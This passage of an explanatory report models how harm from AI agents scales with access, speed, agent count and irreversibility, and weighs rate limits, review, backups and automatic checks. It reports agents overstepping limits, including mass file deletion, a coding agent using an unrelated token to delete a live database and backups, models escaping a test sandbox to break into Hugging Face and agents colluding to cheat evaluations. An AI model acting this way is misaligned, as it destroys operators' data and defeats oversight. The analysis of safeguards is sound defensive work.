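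cost = e^7.68 × records^0.76.

Doubling the number of records raises the cost by about 70%, whereas with an exponent of 1 the cost would double. A breach of 10,000 records costs about $2.3 million, or $234 per record, and one of 100,000 records costs about $13.4 million, or $134 per record. Allowing for statistical error, the exponent is between roughly 0.62 and 0.90, so cost is not proportional to the number of records in this sample.

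Theriot and Gowan (2023), in *Does Decomposing Losses Improve Our Understanding of the Financial Impact*, drew 2,983 data breaches from a larger commercial database. They separated the cost of the immediate response from later costs, such as lawsuits, and from fines and judgments. They also adjusted for company revenue, industry and the type of data.

| Type of cost | Increase with 10% more records | Approximate increase when records double |
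|---|---|---|
| Total cost (Jacobs) | 7.5% | 70% |
| Immediate response | 5% | 40% |
| Later response costs | 2.5% | 20% |
| Fines and judgments | 2% | 15% |

All four rows describe concave curves, which have no flat region at low levels of access. This counts against a general claim that harm is convex in access. Removing an agent's access altogether saves the full expected cost of a breach, but cutting it from 100,000 records to 50,000 saves less than half.

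The type of record can matter more than the number. Theriot and Gowan found that breaches of health data were twice as likely to lead to fines or judgments, and that payment-card data nearly tripled the likelihood of later response costs. The University of Rochester Medical Center paid a $3 million penalty after a breach of 537 health records, or more than $5,500 per record. The health insurer Anthem spent $281 million on its immediate response to a breach of 82 million records, or about $3.40 per record. These two cases are extreme, but they suggest that harm may jump when an agent first gains access to a new type of data, then follow a concave curve, rising more and more slowly as the agent reaches more records of that type.

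None of these formulas predicts the cost of a single breach well. Jacobs's formula missed the true cost by an average of $2.4 million, only slightly less than the $2.7 million average miss from a fixed price per record. ISACA's *The True Cost of a Data Breach* cites Cyentia's finding that a fixed price understates the cost of small breaches and greatly overstates the cost of large ones. Cyentia Institute's *Exaggeration per record* reports that an estimate from a fixed price has about a 74% chance of being wrong by at least 100%, even for the breach sizes the price was meant to cover.

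Selective reporting may also account for part of the concave shape. If cheap small breaches rarely become public, the small breaches in the data are unusually expensive, which makes the curve look flatter than it is. The figures also cover only the company's costs, and harm to the people whose records leak may rise more nearly in proportion to the number of people affected.

Most importantly, these curves show the severity of a breach but not its likelihood, so they don't show expected harm. Suppose every breach exposes all the records within reach, its cost grows as the number of records to the power 0.76, and its probability grows as that number to the power a. Expected harm then grows as the number of records to the power 0.76 + a, and the curve is convex if a exceeds 0.24. When a is 0.24, doubling the records within reach makes a breach only about 18% more likely. Neither dataset can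 show whether the probability rises that fast, because both contain only companies that suffered a breach.

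## How do action rate and the number of agents change the damage?

Speed matters as well as access, because a faster agent does more damage before someone stops it. The simplest account multiplies three numbers:

damage before a stop = actions per second × loss per action × stopping time

Stopping time runs from the first harmful action until the agent halts, so it includes the time people take to notice the problem and decide what to do. Suppose the refund agent starts approving every request, and staff need 15 minutes to stop it. At 20 refunds an hour, it pays five bad refunds, or $200, and at 40 an hour it pays ten, or $400. If the stopping time stays at 15 minutes, the harm curve for severity against action rate is a straight line.

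At very low rates the curve is flat, because the agent can't pay a fraction of a refund. An agent that pays one refund every half hour loses $40 before anyone can react, although the formula predicts $20. If the refunds are evenly spaced, the loss stays at $40 for any rate up to four an hour, which is one refund per stopping time. If staff could stop the agent in half the time, it could work twice as fast before the loss began to rise.

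### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the deletion took 103 seconds, which is about 468 files a second. At that rate, a person who took 30 seconds to react would lose about 14,000 files.

Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) gives more of the developer's account. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a copy of the project for testing fixes. The existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote a new one to clear out the old copy. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, and the script followed them into the live project. Its log recorded 55,550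 deletions, only 7,332 of them from the old copy. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that this was the last of eleven jobs and that the first ten had gone well.

Nobody has independently confirmed the loss. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and the InternetUA article both rely on TechRadar. All the coverage goes back to one Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

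If the account is accurate, 30 seconds is an optimistic estimate of the reaction time. The agent reported the damage only after the script had finished, when there were no files left for it to delete. If nobody stops a script before it finishes, its speed doesn't change the damage. A script ten times slower would have taken about 17 minutes, so a developer who looked an hour later would have lost the same files. The harm curve therefore rises with the action rate, then levels off once the rate is high enough to delete everything within reach before anyone intervenes.

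The agent did all this with one command, so a limit on commands per minute would not have helped. The formula works only if the rate counts the things that can be lost, which here were files.

The loss per action may also change as a failure continues. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make matters worse by acting on it. If each action does more damage than the last, the total loss grows faster than the number of actions.

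### When the reviewer falls behind

The straight line also requires that the time it takes to stop the agent doesn't depend on its action rate. This isn't true when the person who would stop the agent has to review its work one item at a time.

Suppose one member of the shop's staff checks refunds after the agent has paid them, and can check μ = 60 an hour on average. Refunds arrive at a rate of λ an hour. Let L be the average number waiting or under review, and W the average time from a refund's arrival to the end of its review. A new refund finds L others ahead of it on average, and each review takes 1/μ hours, so

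W = (L + 1)/μ.

In the long run L also equals λW, a rule called Little's law. For example, if 30 refunds arrive every hour and each stays for two minutes, there is one in the queue on average. Replacing L with λW and solving for W gives

W = 1/(μ − λ).

In the table, every refund is bad once the agent starts to fail, and the reviewer stops the agent after checking the first bad refund. The loss counts the further refunds the agent pays before the reviewer stops it.

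| Refunds per hour | Average time to finish the review | Further bad refunds | Loss | Loss if the time stayed at 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 1 | $40 | $40 |
| 54 | 10 minutes | 9 | $360 | $72 |
| 59 | 1 hour | 59 | $2,360 | $79 |

Raising the rate from 30 refunds an hour to 54 multiplies the loss by nine, and raising it to 59 multiplies the loss by more than six again. At 60 or above, the backlog never settles. At 70, for example, it grows by ten refunds every hour. Sixty an hour is a true threshold, and the shop can find it by timing its reviewer, without waiting for the agent to fail.

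The formula assumes that refunds arrive independently at random, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), and that a single reviewer takes refunds in order and skips none. If every review took exactly a minute, the average wait before a review at 59 refunds an hour would drop from 59 minutes to 29.5. If refunds arrived in bursts, the average wait would be longer. The threshold would stay at 60 refunds an hour in both cases.

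If the agent has to wait for approval before it pays, a single agent can't build up a backlog, because it sends no new requests while it waits. Delays then take up the shop's time but don't lose it money. The risk is that a reviewer under pressure may clear requests by checking them less carefully.

TechSpot's *Anthropic ditched Git for its own version control system* (2026) reports that Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September. If people had spent one minute checking each change, they would have needed about 42 hours of work a day in May and more than 500 by September.

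### Do reviewers stop looking?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. Between the earlier and later parts of each person's record, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

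This looks like reviewers paying less attention as their queue grew, but the agents' code may simply have improved, which Yu and colleagues could not measure. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. That rules out a general increase in leniency, but it is consistent with both fatigue and better agent code. The stronger evidence for fatigue is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments.

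Users accept permission prompts far more often than these reviewers approved code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most commands are safe, so a careful user would also accept nearly all of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual commands.

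To measure attention, a research vendor hired by Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also sells the automatic check it compared with the testers.

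Taken at face value, these figures mean that fatigue adds little harm per command. The testers missed most dangerous commands from the start, so the share that gets through rises only from 83% to 95%, an increase of about one seventh. The proportional increase would be much larger with a good reviewer. If someone who normally catches 95% of dangerous commands slipped to 83%, the harm that got through would more than triple.

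Even an alert reader would miss the danger in some prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The prompt for the script that deleted the 48,218 files could have looked just as harmless.

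Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Accepting a prompt may therefore be weak evidence of trust.

With experience, many users stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) rather than 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from checking every action to monitoring and stepping in. An operator who makes that move depends entirely on the stopping time to limit damage. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, but the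 longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so interruptions aren't necessarily a safety measure.

### Fewer prompts and an automatic reviewer

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can act freely because it can't reach anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving sandboxed actions cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The same cut would reduce 54 requests an hour to about nine, and the average time in the reviewer's queue from ten minutes to just over one. But a badly configured sandbox removes the prompts without containing the damage.

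Another remedy is to replace the human reviewer with a model that checks actions before they run. Anthropic introduced this in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) and made it the default on its individual and team plans in August. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and its success rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Unlike with a tired human reviewer, harm should therefore stay roughly proportional to the number of dangerous commands.

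It did slightly worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Because users chose their own mode and Anthropic examined only flagged sessions, the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and what they used it for.

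Removing the prompts without adding another safeguard is riskier. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when the user had given the agent full access without a sandbox or automatic review. Like the incident catalogues, these cases don't show how often such failures occur.

### More agents, and new ways to fail

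Two agents that each pay 20 refunds an hour have the same total rate as one that pays 40. If agents fail independently and staff can stop any one of them in 15 minutes, doubling the number of agents while keeping each agent's rate the same doubles expected harm.

Usually, though, the agents share a supervisor. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who often runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when needed. Suppose a supervisor instead visits each agent in turn for five minutes. With four agents, a round takes 20 minutes, so a failure that starts at a random moment lasts ten minutes on average before the supervisor's next visit. With eight agents, it lasts 20 minutes on average. Twice as many agents might also fail, so expected harm is four times as large, and the curve is convex but has no threshold.

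A shared defect makes the worst days worse, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of failing each day. If they fail independently, one fails per day on average, and four or five fail on the worst 1% of days. If a fault in their common model makes them all fail together on 1% of days, the average is still one per day, but all 100 fail on the worst days. Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that the risk from a shared model doesn't average out, however many agents an operator adds.

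Some failures need more than one agent. In *claude code ate my repo* (spikelab), a programmer describes a commit, or saved set of changes, that deleted 876 files although nobody had asked for any deletion. Ten Claude Code sessions were working on the same project and shared one staging area, the file that lists what goes into the next commit, so one session's changes could get mixed up with another's. Ten sessions form 45 pairs that can interfere, and twenty form 190, so this kind of harm can grow much faster than the number of agents. Giving each session its own staging area would remove this source of interference, however many sessions there are.

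### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. TechTarget reports that the models were working on a cybersecurity challenge and were trying to get the answers to an internal test. Many agents can run on the same model at once, and an SC Media UK headline refers to 1,200 OpenAI agents that colluded to cheat evaluations before the attack.

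It isn't clear that the break-in required so many agents. TechTarget also reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breached an outside company during a test and that Claude models entered three organisations' systems. It doesn't mention large groups of agents in either case. Unauthorised access to a company's systems is the same kind of harm however many agents are involved, although a larger group can try more approaches at once.

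Collusion is a different kind of harm because it requires at least two agents. However, the incident doesn't show at what number of agents, between 2 and 1,200, the damage rose. Researchers could test this by giving the same challenge to groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with matched control groups that can't communicate. If harm per agent stayed the same at every group size, with or without communication, adding agents would only increase the total harm. If harm per agent rose with group size only when the agents could communicate, operators would do better to restrict communication than the number of agents.

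### Rate limits, pauses and automatic stops

A rate limit keeps the agent on the left-hand part of the curve without changing the curve's slope. With a limit of 100 file deletions a minute, the runaway script would have needed more than nine hours to finish, and a developer who looked within 30 minutes would have lost at most 3,000 files. The limit would also have slowed the legitimate part of the job, clearing 7,332 old files, from seconds to 73 minutes. The period over which the limit applies matters too, because a limit of 6,000 an hour has the same average rate, but the script could have deleted all 6,000 files in the first 11 seconds.

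A pause limits how much the agent can do between checks. If the refund agent must stop after every 50 refunds until someone has checked them, and the check always catches a failure, the loss can't exceed $2,000, however fast the agent works. The curve of severity against rate is therefore flat once the loss reaches $2,000. If the reviewer catches a bad batch with probability p, the agent completes 1/p batches on average before someone stops it. At 90%, that costs about $2,200. With a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, at 13.6%, the agent would complete about seven batches on average, at a cost of about $14,700. Faster agents also send the reviewer batches more often, so the flat region ends at the rate where the reviewer starts to become less attentive.

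An automatic stop shortens the stopping time by halting the agent when a measurement crosses a preset limit. If it had halted the deletion within a second, the developer would have lost about 468 live files instead of 14,000 after 30 seconds. But an automatic stop helps only with failures it can detect. If it stops nine in ten failures within a second and a person stops the rest after 30 seconds, the average loss falls to about 1,800 files. The one failure in ten it misses accounts for three quarters of that. The tail loss is still 14,000 files, because the worst 1% of failures are all ones it misses.

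Claude Code's automatic check includes a stop of this kind. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must go back to asking the user, and if no user is available the program ends. This limits repeated attempts, which matters because agents look for another route when refused permission, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out. A harmful action can still get through before the stop takes effect. If each harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the check, at least one of the first three would succeed 43% of the time.

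A safeguard can lengthen the stopping time. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes a case in which Claude Code was clearing a cache when a quoting error in a command started a much larger deletion. According to the blog, the agent's own safety checks then prevented it from stopping the deletion. An operator who relies on an emergency stop should therefore test that it works while the other safeguards are on.

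If the first harmful action does all the damage and nobody can undo it, stopping the agents afterward doesn't help. Only prevention reduces the risk, as Nagaraj and Lee's proof about irreversible harm implies.

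## When does a mistake stop being reversible?

A mistake stops being reversible once nobody can repair it, which may be days after the action or at the same instant. Recoverability is the product of two chances:

recoverability = chance of noticing in time × chance of repair once noticed

Suppose the refund shop holds every refund for a day and staff check once a week. A bad refund is equally likely to occur at any time between checks, so it has a one in seven chance of being checked during its hold. If staff can cancel 95% of the bad refunds they find during the hold, recoverability is about 14%. Either checking daily or holding refunds for a week would raise it to 95%.

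Delay also makes repair harder. The hosting company Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days (Railway, *Backups*). The table shows how this affects a customer who uses all three schedules and discovers that an agent has been corrupting records.

| Days before anyone notices | Newest clean backup predates the error by at most |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 1 day |
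| Up to 20 | 7 days |
| Up to 59 | 30 days |
| 90 or more | No clean backup left |

Backups are useful only if the agent can't delete them too. If an operator keeps three copies and each has an independent 10% chance of being unusable, all three fail one time in a thousand. But if one credential can delete the data and all three copies, a single mistake can make repair impossible, however quickly someone notices.

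The harm curve for access can jump when a mistake becomes irreversible. Suppose recoverability is 95%, so 5% of the expected damage is permanent. If a new permission lets the same mistake also delete the backups, all of the damage is permanent, and expected harm is twenty times as large even though the agent is no more likely to make the mistake.

### Three deleted databases

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one delete request to Railway, which hosted the company's data. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that this deleted the live database and its backups in nine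 seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed for a single workspace, project or environment, but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Both versions imply that the agent's scope was much wider than its owner intended. A narrower token might not have helped, though, because a token for managing the live site's domains would presumably have needed access to the live environment.

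The backups were in the same volume as the data, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data on Sunday, two days after the deletion and within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Railway had kept separate offsite copies in case of disasters.

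The DataTalks.Club deletion happened two months earlier, on February 26. The site's owner had let Claude Code run Terraform, which creates and removes cloud systems according to a file listing what exists. alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* explains that this file was on an old computer, so Terraform began creating duplicates of existing systems. While the agent was removing the duplicates, the owner gave it an archive containing the old file. The agent loaded the file and ran a command to destroy everything listed in it, including the live database. The automatic snapshots were also deleted. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that the owner couldn't see and restored everything 24 hours after the deletion.

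In July, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command that wipes a disposable "shadow" database before using it, but gave the command the live database's address. Antipov reports that the command reset all 22 tables, and that two disappeared completely because the outdated files used to rebuild the database didn't include them. Backups restored only part of the data. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Both accounts rely on the developer's Reddit post.

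| | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club | July deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Token for the whole hosting account | Terraform commands on live systems | Direct access to the live database |
| Copies | In the deleted volume, plus the host's offsite copies | Snapshots deleted with the database, plus one that only Amazon could see | Partial backups and other sources, location not reported |
| What came back | All data | All data | Most content, some of it rebuilt |
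| Time | About two days | 24 hours | Not reported |

In all three cases the owner learned of the loss quickly, within about an hour at DataTalks.Club and within ten minutes at PocketOS. The outcomes differed because of which copies survived. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered everything from copies the agent couldn't reach, but neither owner had known those copies existed.

Other Railway customers may not be as fortunate. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer deleted the wrong volume with the same type of request. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer asked for any surviving copy, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway announced that all deletions now had a 48-hour undo window. But when whoszsubham (2026), in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*,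 reported a command-line deletion in June, Railway again replied that such deletions were permanent, although its storage team would look for surviving data. Crane's post about PocketOS had drawn more than 6.8 million views and the chief executive's attention, which most customers can't expect.

Keeping copies in several places doesn't help if one deletion removes them all. In 2024, without any AI agent involved, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund that had $124 billion in assets. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that copies in other regions did not stop the deletion, and that the fund kept its data only because it also had a backup with another company.

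Restoring every record doesn't undo all the harm. On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. An operator who counts only records that were never recovered would score the incident as harmless.

### Undoing a mistake without undoing later work

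*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. PocketOS got all its data back, but the data wasn't exactly restorable by this standard because its recovery depended on Railway.

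Other tests covered files that someone else edited after the agent had changed them. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's change but erased the other person's work in all eight cases. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, a program that merged the versions removed only the agent's change in all four cases. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file for a person to sort out. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. In a busy system, the chance of undoing an agent's change without losing other people's work can therefore fall with every hour of delay, even if the backup never expires.

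Software can always remove a mistake from an agent's working context, but *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that the agent's effects on the outside world can be only partly rolled back. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and environment together, while keeping a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower form of recovery, from cases where a server carries out a request but its confirmation never arrives. An agent that tries again may pay a bill twice. Without the fault, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of runs. On tasks they could do normally, they recovered from the fault 46.7% of the time. Agents using plain retries duplicated an action in 53.3% of runs.

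The best remedy depended on the server. Some servers accept an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognise and ignore a repeated request. On a wire-transfer task, these keys raised recovery from 65% to 100%. A private log of the agent's own actions barely helped, because the agent couldn't tell from it whether the server had acted. Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between ordinary performance and recovery in commercial models. These results don't measure how often agents can restore deleted data, which may be harder.

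*AquaMend* (2026) compares reversible and irreversible mistakes using simulated agents that act in a physical environment. Its method corrected 99.9% of episodes when actions were reversible and 50% when some were not. In the other half, the method referred the problem elsewhere instead of trying to undo it. A version with perfect information also corrected only 50%, so better diagnosis would not have raised the success rate.

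### The proof that only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee divide an agent's losses into recoverable ones, which review and undo can reduce almost to zero, and catastrophic, irreversible ones, which only prevention can reduce. They prove that when the irreversible losses are large and frequent enough, no amount of detection or undo can bring the tail loss within an acceptable limit.

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in one episode and θ the least it can cost. If p is below 1%, catastrophes can fill a share p/0.01 of the worst 1% of episodes, at a cost of θ or more each. If p is 1% or higher, they can fill the whole tail. With perfect review and undo but no prevention,

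tail loss ≥ θ × min(1, p/0.01).

In Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative example, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59% of episodes. The tail loss is then at least $29,708, but the operator accepts only $2,500. The simulated tail loss is higher, at $147,979, because most catastrophes cost more than the minimum. The result doesn't apply to every irreversible action. If the same $50,000 loss happened once in 100,000 episodes, the lower bound would be $50.

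The proof relies on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. This is true of a weekly audit but not of a reviewer who must approve a transfer before the bank sends it. Confirmation by a simulated user prevented all harm in the ROGUE-AI replications, and review blocked some irreversible actions in Nagaraj and Lee's own simulation.

Suppose review prevents a share v of catastrophes. Their probability falls to p(1 − v), and the lower bound in the example falls in proportion. The bound meets the $2,500 limit only if v is at least about 92%. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, which would leave the bound at about $3,300. The human testers refused 13.6%, which would leave it at about $25,700. Those rates come from a different task, but they suggest that review must be unusually reliable to substitute for removing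 the permission.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as prevention. Nagaraj and Lee count sending an irreversible action through a separate process with its own authorisation, which could be human approval. Their proof rules out relying on controls that act after the point of no return, which an operator can sometimes move.

### Delaying the point of no return

With soft deletion, a request to delete data hides it and schedules it to be erased at the end of a set window. Staff can restore the data until then. If restoring it is otherwise simple, a graph of permanent data loss against the time it takes to notice the mistake is flat for the length of the window and then jumps. The operator knows where the jump is because the operator, or the hosting company, chose the length of the window.

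A 48-hour recovery window can still be too short. If an agent deletes something at 5 p.m. on Friday and staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed. Every route to deletion also needs the same window. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour window, but the agent used an API that didn't. And if the agent has permission to empty the trash, the window offers little protection.

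Snapshots stored outside the agent's account protect against a wider range of mistakes. A scheduled job copies the data to a second account where the agent's credentials don't work. The job should be able to add copies there but not delete old ones. After a loss, staff restore the latest clean copy and lose only the changes made since. To test its backups, DataTalks.Club now restores the latest backup to a new database every night and runs a simple query on it. It also turned on deletion protection, though alexeyondata notes that someone could still turn this off from the command line.

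In a staged commit, the agent prepares a list of changes, and nothing changes until a person has compared the list with the current system and applied it. alexeyondata now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands by hand. This review works only if the reviewer understands the list. Before the DataTalks.Club deletion, the agent announced that it would run the destroy command, and the owner let it continue because the explanation sounded logical. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out in advance how to undo an action, so that a reviewer can inspect the steps before approving the action.

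A settlement delay does the same for payments. When the agent orders a payment, the system reserves the money but sends it only after a hold ends, and staff can cancel the payment until then. The refund shop's one-day hold works this way, but it makes honest customers wait. If Lobstar Wilde's wallet had held large transfers for a day, its owner could have cancelled the $441,000 gift.

A system can hold an email before sending it, but once a stranger has read confidential information in it, deleting the email doesn't undo the disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete the message. Delays also don't prevent disruption. A soft-deleted database is recoverable for 48 hours, but the website that depends on it may stop working immediately.

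### How many actions are irreversible?

In its 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions from records of what the agents did, and nobody tried to reverse them. Such a record can show that an agent deleted a database, but often not whether a backup exists or who can reach it. For example, the deletion at PocketOS would have looked permanent, but it turned out to be reversible.

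The low figure also reflects what people use agents for. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in the study. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, which makes many of their agents' changes easy to undo. An agent that pays suppliers or writes to customers could have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

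Even if few actions are irreversible, many tasks can include one. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one. The true share is probably lower because irreversible actions may cluster in the same tasks, such as when an agent sends several emails.

Waghmare and Sufi counted tools instead of actions. They rated 536 tools on 20 servers and labelled 115 irreversible, which is 21% of all the tools and 57% of the 203 that change anything. This is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%, because an agent may have many tools for sending or deleting things but spend most of its time reading.

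The labels are drafts written with AI help. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help, and left 75 ratings unchanged, rated 67 tools as harder to undo, and rated six as easier. Some of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might see a change and who could repair it, which depend on where an operator uses the tool. Whether closing a browser tab loses unsaved text depends on the browser. In the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but in Safari the box came back empty.

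## What do trading losses and trading limits show?

Trading is the best-measured case of automated action under limits. A firm that buys shares by mistake can usually sell them again, and the difference in price shows what the mistake cost. Exchanges record the time, price and size of each trade, and regulators investigate the worst failures and publish the details. Most professional trading now uses algorithms, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets regulator.

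Trading firms set limits on their software that resemble an agent's operating parameters. They cap order size, the number or value of shares in one instruction to buy or sell, much as the refund shop caps a single refund. A position limit caps what the firm may hold or owe in total, so it works like a cumulative cap. A price band blocks orders priced too far from the current market price. Software applies such limits in a pre-trade check, before the order leaves the firm.

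### A cost that grows faster than the order

Large orders push the price against whoever places them. A buyer takes the cheapest shares on offer first and has to pay more for the rest. Traders therefore split a large order into many small ones, but the price still climbs as they buy. On average, the climb follows the square-root law:

price move = c × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

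Daily volatility is the size of a typical day's price change, and c is roughly one. Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2%, c is one, and investors trade $100 million of the share a day. A $1 million order, which is 1% of that volume, moves the price by 2% × √0.01, or 0.2%. A $4 million order, or 4% of the volume, moves it by 0.4%.

The buyer pays the final price only for the last shares. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) notes that the price also follows a square root while the order is under way. The average height of a square-root curve is two thirds of its final height, so the total cost is two thirds of the final price move times the order size. The cost is therefore proportional to the order size to the power 1.5.

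| Order | Share of daily volume | Final price move | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 0.25% | 0.1% | $167 |
| $1 million | 1% | 0.2% | $1,333 |
| $4 million | 4% | 0.4% | $10,667 |
| $16 million | 16% | 0.8% | $85,333 |

An order four times as large costs eight times as much to execute, so the curve of severity against order size is convex, unlike the concave curve for a spending cap. The cost rises faster than the order size because each extra dollar is traded at a worse price than the one before.

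Like the refund shop's convex curve, this one has no flat start and no threshold. Doubling the order multiplies the cost by about 2.8, whether the original order is $250,000 or $4 million. A firm that tolerates a cost of $10,000 could allow orders of up to about $3.8 million, and one that tolerates $1,000 could allow up to about $825,000.

### Where the law holds and where it fails

Earlier studies, many based on a single firm's trades, estimated the exponent of the price move at between 0.4 and 0.7, where a square root is 0.5. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) measured it using records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They counted a trader's consecutive orders in the same direction on the same day as one large order, and kept only those that took more than a minute.

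Across 2,299 measurements for individual stocks, the exponent averaged 0.489. Sato and Kanazawa then simulated a market in which the exponent was exactly 0.5. Their method again gave 0.489, with almost as much variation between stocks, so the small shortfall from 0.5 and most of the variation probably come from the method. The exponents for 1,293 individual traders varied more but averaged 0.493.

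Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on 178 days of trading in Apple shares. The data didn't identify the traders, so Vasaikar had to reconstruct the large orders. A square root fitted better than a straight line or a logarithm. The height of the curve, set by the coefficient c, is less settled than its shape. The coefficient averaged 0.84 in Tokyo, but for Apple it was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias.

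Trading more slowly doesn't seem to reduce the cost of an order. According to *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which uses the same Tokyo data, the price move depends on the size of the order but not on how long it takes. A limit on pace would give staff more time to stop a mistaken order, but it wouldn't reduce the cost of one that was completed.

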